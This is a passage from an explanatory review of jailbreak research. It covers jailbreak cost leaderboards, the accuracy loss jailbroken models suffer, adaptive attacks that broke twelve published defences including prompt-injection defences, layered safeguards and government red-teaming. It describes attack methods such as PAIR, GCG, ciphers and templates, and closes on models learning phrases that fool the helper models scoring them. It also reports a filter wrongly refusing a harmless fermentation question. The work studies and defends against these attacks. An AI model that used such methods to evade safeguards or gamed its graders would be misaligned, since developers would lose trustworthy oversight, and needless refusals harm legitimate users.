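The research nonprofit FAR.AI runs a leaderboard that reports the cost of finding a jailbreak instead of its success rate. It estimates what an attacker would spend to find one reusable jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. The team found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that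 finding one would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and an expert might do better.

The estimated price of a jailbreak also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. In the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the automated judge's verdicts matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 33% of the real biology jailbreaks. Missed jailbreaks make a model look more expensive to break than it is.

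### Publishing the attacks

Many researchers had kept their jailbreak prompts private for fear of misuse. Chao and colleagues published theirs after showing them to leading AI companies. They argue that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines can find most of the information the 100 requests ask for, and that developers can train models on the archived prompts to resist them.

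The point about search engines is the weakest, because a template that works on one of the 100 requests may also work on a request for something much harder to find. There is some evidence that the release helped developers. GCG's success rate had been 47% on GPT-3.5, and after the release it fell to about 5% on the GPT models, probably because OpenAI patched them. Such patches also make results on commercial models hard to reproduce, even when the prompts are public.

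Within two months of JailbreakBench's release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using its requests, prompts or judge. It is less clear how well the benchmark has been maintained since. Its requests were last updated on 26 September 2024, according to its Hugging Face page, but the team may still add results to the leaderboard, which is on a separate site. Stanford's AIMS Lab lists the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish new entries.

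### Is the answer any good?

A judge can decide that a reply is harmful and detailed without knowing whether it is correct. Only an expert could check real instructions for a weapon, and even an expert would not know how well the model could have answered without its safety training. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun et al., 2025), an ETH-led study that Tramèr co-authored, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

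The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and a set of competition maths problems. To make Llama 3.1 models refuse a topic, they wrote the ban into the system prompt or fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded the maths problems to mention things like bombs. Because odd wording might itself confuse a model, they also wrote a version that mentioned things like unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version.

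They then ran eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated the jailbreak tax:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 70B's BaseUtil on the school maths problems is 93.9%. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 800 of the 1,000 problems, and 376 of those answers are correct. JailUtil is then 376/800, or 47%, and the tax is (93.9 − 47) / 93.9, or about 50%. The 200 refusals lower the attack's success rate but do not affect the tax.

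The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between methods. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing reduced accuracy only slightly, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the model complying. PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths by up to 91%, so that it solved about 8% of the problems it answered. The highest loss in the study was 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

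Attacks with similar success rates often reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts, so ranking jailbreaks by success rate can't show which ones give useful answers. In one case, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but made a mistake halfway through and answered 7 kilograms when the right answer was 20. A judge looking for compliance and specific detail could easily count that reply as a success.

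### Does the tax shrink as models improve?

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the jailbreak tax is lower for more capable models. For most attacks, it stayed about as high across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning.

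The table gives the accuracy of those two on each of the study's five benchmarks, without a jailbreak and averaged over the 28 jailbreaks. The benchmarks where step-by-step reasoning helps least come first.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
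| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios (molecular cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |

Most of the remaining jailbreak tax on Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning problems, which need long chains of reasoning. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by about 22% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues call the link between the tax and reasoning suggestive, since they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

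The two studies used different attacks, which may explain much of their disagreement. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks disguise the question in a cipher, and a stronger model is better at decoding it. PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt, and a larger target model can't recover information that the rewriting lost or garbled. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They tested one company's models on harmless biology questions, so they have to assume that harmful tasks behave the same way.

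Jailbreaks may still substantially reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and delegating to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its scores by 40% on average. The ciphers were hard to maintain throughout a task, and the model often reverted to plain text, so a better-designed attack might lower scores less.

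Attackers also have no reason to use an average jailbreak when a better one is available. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy on the five benchmarks under the jailbreak that best evaded Anthropic's deployed filters. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

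## Can defences make aligned models robust, and how much does it matter?

If strong models answer nearly as well through a jailbreak as without one, developers have to prevent jailbreaks. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that another decade of research may bring little progress on preventing them. Three of the four authors, including Tramèr, are at ETH, and the fourth is Carlini. They start from a much simpler problem that researchers have failed to solve.

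### The simpler problem

A digital image stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255. In a common robustness test for image classifiers, the attacker may change each number by at most 8:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

Here xᵢ is one value in the original image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and x′ᵢ is the same value after the attack. On the original scale, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. People hardly notice changes this small, so the correct label stays the same. The attack succeeds if the classifier's label changes. A classifier that fails this test is insecure, but one that passes may still be insecure, because real attackers don't have to obey the limit. The exact rule lets researchers compare defences.

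In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini estimated that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years. On a standard set of small images, the best accuracy under attack had risen steadily until 2020 and then levelled off. Many published defences did not work at all, as Carlini demonstrated with one from a leading security conference. The defence's own test attack had raised the classifier's accuracy instead of lowering it. Changing one character in the code reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 92% on unaltered images.

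Jailbreak research has no equivalent of the 8/255 rule. Harm has no formal definition, so researchers rely on judges, which make the errors already described and also create a loophole. A developer could build the judge into the defence and block every reply it flags, giving the defence a perfect score no matter what the judge missed.

There is also no natural limit on the prompts an attacker can use, because a harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt was. The exceptions are trivial, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just typed. Attacks on image classifiers are more limited because they must leave the right answer unchanged. Someone who replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog hasn't fooled the classifier.

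Nobody has an efficient way to search for the worst prompt. Gradients work poorly on text, and Rando and colleagues note that people still find better attacks than algorithms do. Carlini said in the talk that text might be easier to defend than images, because it gives an attacker far fewer dimensions. But Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and doubted that anyone could do this for a language model.

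Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They point out that researchers have also lost a way to check their tests. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if a defence appears to survive, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so a failed attack could mean either a robust model or a faulty test. Carlini and colleagues' brute-force test was one way around this problem, because its solutions were known.

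Both groups want researchers to study narrower, measurable problems. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing one type of harm at a time. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even if nobody can measure the harm precisely, but they want each paper to state whether its aim is to do that or to advance scientific understanding.

### Twelve defences under attack

Later in 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH and elsewhere tested whether published defences for language models were any better than the old ones for images. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they attacked 12 defences, each with a method adapted to it. Some of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on examples of attacks. The rest use filters, or checks that are supposed to be hidden from the attacker.

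Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the success rate rose from a reported 2% on a fixed list of attacks to 96% under adaptive attack. Against the two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks, the rates were 98% and 100%. The team tested the other ten on prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI assistant will read.

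The original evaluations had mostly reused old attack prompts or run general-purpose algorithms with small budgets. Their low scores were misleading for the same reason as Vicuna's 8% in 2023.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a shared set of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, since a scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it.

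The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each one's original test procedure. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. By their standard, a defence is broken even if the attack needs a cluster of graphics cards running for 24 hours. A company worried about casual misuse might still find such a defence useful, and the team recommends filters for that purpose.

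In a paper published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defence separately, while commercial chatbots use several at once. They say their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but their main results are for single defences, so one could still argue that a well-built combination of safeguards could do better.

### Reasons for optimism

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their pessimism. One is that the work looks harder because researchers have finally moved on to real problems. The 8/255 rule was always artificial, and researchers could invent a similar rule for chatbots, such as allowing only jailbreaks of a fixed length, but most prefer to study what attackers can actually do. Rando and colleagues reply that a field that can't solve the narrow version has little hope of solving the broad one. The two sides disagree partly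 about how to divide effort, since a company needs to know about working attacks on its product whether or not they advance the science.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than classification errors, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain content altogether, while a classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never apply that label to a cat. But the same content can take many forms, and a user can split a forbidden request into innocent questions. A chatbot trained never to give a soup recipe might still explain how to make stock, how long lentils take to cook and how much salt to add.

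Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, makes a stronger version of this argument in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Gleave spent most of a decade of work on adversarial robustness convinced that the problem was unsolvable, but now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants long, detailed help with something harmful. An attack on a classifier only has to flip one label, whereas a jailbroken chatbot has to understand the harmful request and write thousands of tokens about it without setting off a monitor. Models that reason step by step also tend to spell out what they are about to do, which gives a monitor more evidence.

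Gleave is less hopeful about requests that could be harmless or harmful. Malicious software can look much like ordinary systems programming, so a strict filter would also block paying customers. Developers can be stricter about biology, but strict filters there also flag harmless questions. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as a biology risk and passed it to a less capable model.

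### Do layers of safeguards hold?

The other two objections are that layered safeguards may be good enough, and that newer models are harder to attack. Suppose a chatbot has three layers of protection, and each misses one harmful request in ten. If the misses are independent, only one request in 1,000 gets past all three. But an attacker needs only one prompt that all three miss, and can keep searching for it. The layers may also share weaknesses. Gleave gives the example of filters that read the model's internal activity, which make the layers less independent.

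Rando and colleagues agree that layers of defence protect users, but object that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems, as happened with Stable Diffusion's filter and its hidden concept list. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but say that most of the improvement has been against typical attacks, not the worst ones.

Government testers have since measured some of that improvement. Xander Davies leads the team that attacks AI systems at the UK government's AI Security Institute. His December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a public attack, but took over seven hours to break the second. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort, but adds that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every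 system it has tested.

Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In one attack contest, Davies found that models' general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Protection is therefore uneven. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful topics.

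Attackers have beaten even the safeguards that take longest to break. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters around its models, failed completely only once in more than 3,700 hours of human attacks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that got past them, using as its only feedback whether the system had blocked each input. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

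CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response* describes a more consequential case, in which Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. The US government responded with export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. Anthropic restored the model with an updated filter that it says blocks that exploit more than 99% of the time. This shows that developers can fix a known vulnerability, but gives little indication of how well the model will resist the next attack.

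The most favourable results for layered safeguards come from FAR.AI's leaderboard, on which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard* report, 1,500 combinations of known techniques also failed to produce a universal (reusable) jailbreak for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Yet CybersecAsia says the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours. OpenAI may have fixed it before FAR.AI ran its tests. Both results could also be right, because FAR.AI used only prepared attacks that don't adapt to the target. FAR.AI acknowledges in its report that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. A perfect score on the leaderboard therefore doesn't answer the objection that Nasr and colleagues raise.

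The leaderboard is more informative about poorly defended models. Of the 500 combinations an expert chose, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one field, and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's, so strong safeguards at two companies don't protect the public from misuse of other companies' models.

Layered defences help even less when a developer publishes a model's weights, since users can remove the filters, as they could with Stable Diffusion. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's best systems can take a determined expert weeks.

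With closed models, much depends on how quickly developers learn of new jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it.

### Measuring robustness by cost

If every system can be broken, it is more useful to measure how much effort that takes, which security engineers call the work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. In the paper's example, one model complies with a harmful request immediately and another complies only on the tenth attempt. If the attacker has ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as many attempts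 to break.

The main measure is the average computation spent per request by the time an attack has worked on half of the requests. The table shows it in trillions of operations for GCG, PAIR and a set of handwritten templates. Tulu 3 is useful here because its developers released a version from each stage of training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before fine-tuning | 59 | 11 | 9 |
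| After fine-tuning on examples | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| After preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

"Not reached" means that the attack had worked on fewer than half of the requests after ten steps. Tulu 3 was most robust after fine-tuning on examples, and the later training stages made it easier to attack. But Meade and colleagues had found with GCG that models trained on preferences were more robust, so the type of training alone doesn't determine robustness.

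The extra safety training for Qwen3-4B made PAIR 43% more expensive and the templates only 16% more expensive. It also made the model more vulnerable to GCG, whose success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the training used attacks written in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

Larger models cost more to attack, but the increase depended heavily on the method. From the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models, the cost of GCG rose 20-fold and the cost of the templates rose 2.8-fold. The templates were already the cheapest of the three attacks, so an attacker who chose the cheapest method would face only the 2.8-fold increase.

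None of these attacks took enough computation to deter anyone. A GCG run on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the attacks were not adapted to them. GCG normally runs for about 500 steps, so a model that withstood ten may not be robust. The study offers a better way to compare models, but its figures don't show how much computation it takes to break the leading commercial systems.

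Davies's hours and FAR.AI's dollar estimates are also limited as measures of safety because they cover only the work of finding a jailbreak. Once someone finds and shares one that works on many requests, others can use it with almost no time or money until the developer fixes it.

### What does a jailbreak say about alignment?

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that a single failure of a very capable model could be devastating. On this view, worst-case robustness is part of alignment. Rando and colleagues likewise say that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

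Carlini's talk gives another reason to care about robustness, even if nobody is attacking. If a determined adversary can't make a model deceive its user, the model is unlikely to do so by accident. This is a good argument as long as the adversary is strong, but a successful jailbreak doesn't show that the model would cause harm without one, because the attack may rely on a string of nonsense characters that no ordinary user would type.

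Some researchers think the field pays too much attention to such attacks. An abstract from a 2025 ICML workshop, *How (not) to hack AI?*, argues that work on worst-case adversaries takes up a disproportionate share of the literature, and that researchers rarely consider whether the jailbreaks they find are relevant to real safety problems.

Researchers at FAR.AI have argued that an aligned model can still be exploitable, and that this need not be dangerous in itself. They worry more about the helper models that developers use to train or check other models. Suppose a helper scores summaries for accuracy, and a developer trains a second model to get high scores. If certain phrases cause the helper to give high scores to bad summaries, training will reward the second model for using them. This can happen without a human attacker, because the training process is itself a search for outputs that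 the helper rates highly.

Nasr and colleagues ran into a similar problem. The automated judges that scored their attacks could themselves be manipulated, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand. A developer can't do that for every answer in a large training run. Increasing the computation needed to fool the helper may not help much either, since the developer is already paying for the computation that searches for the helper's weaknesses. The danger is smaller when a helper only inspects a finished model, because its verdicts then don't affect what the model learns.
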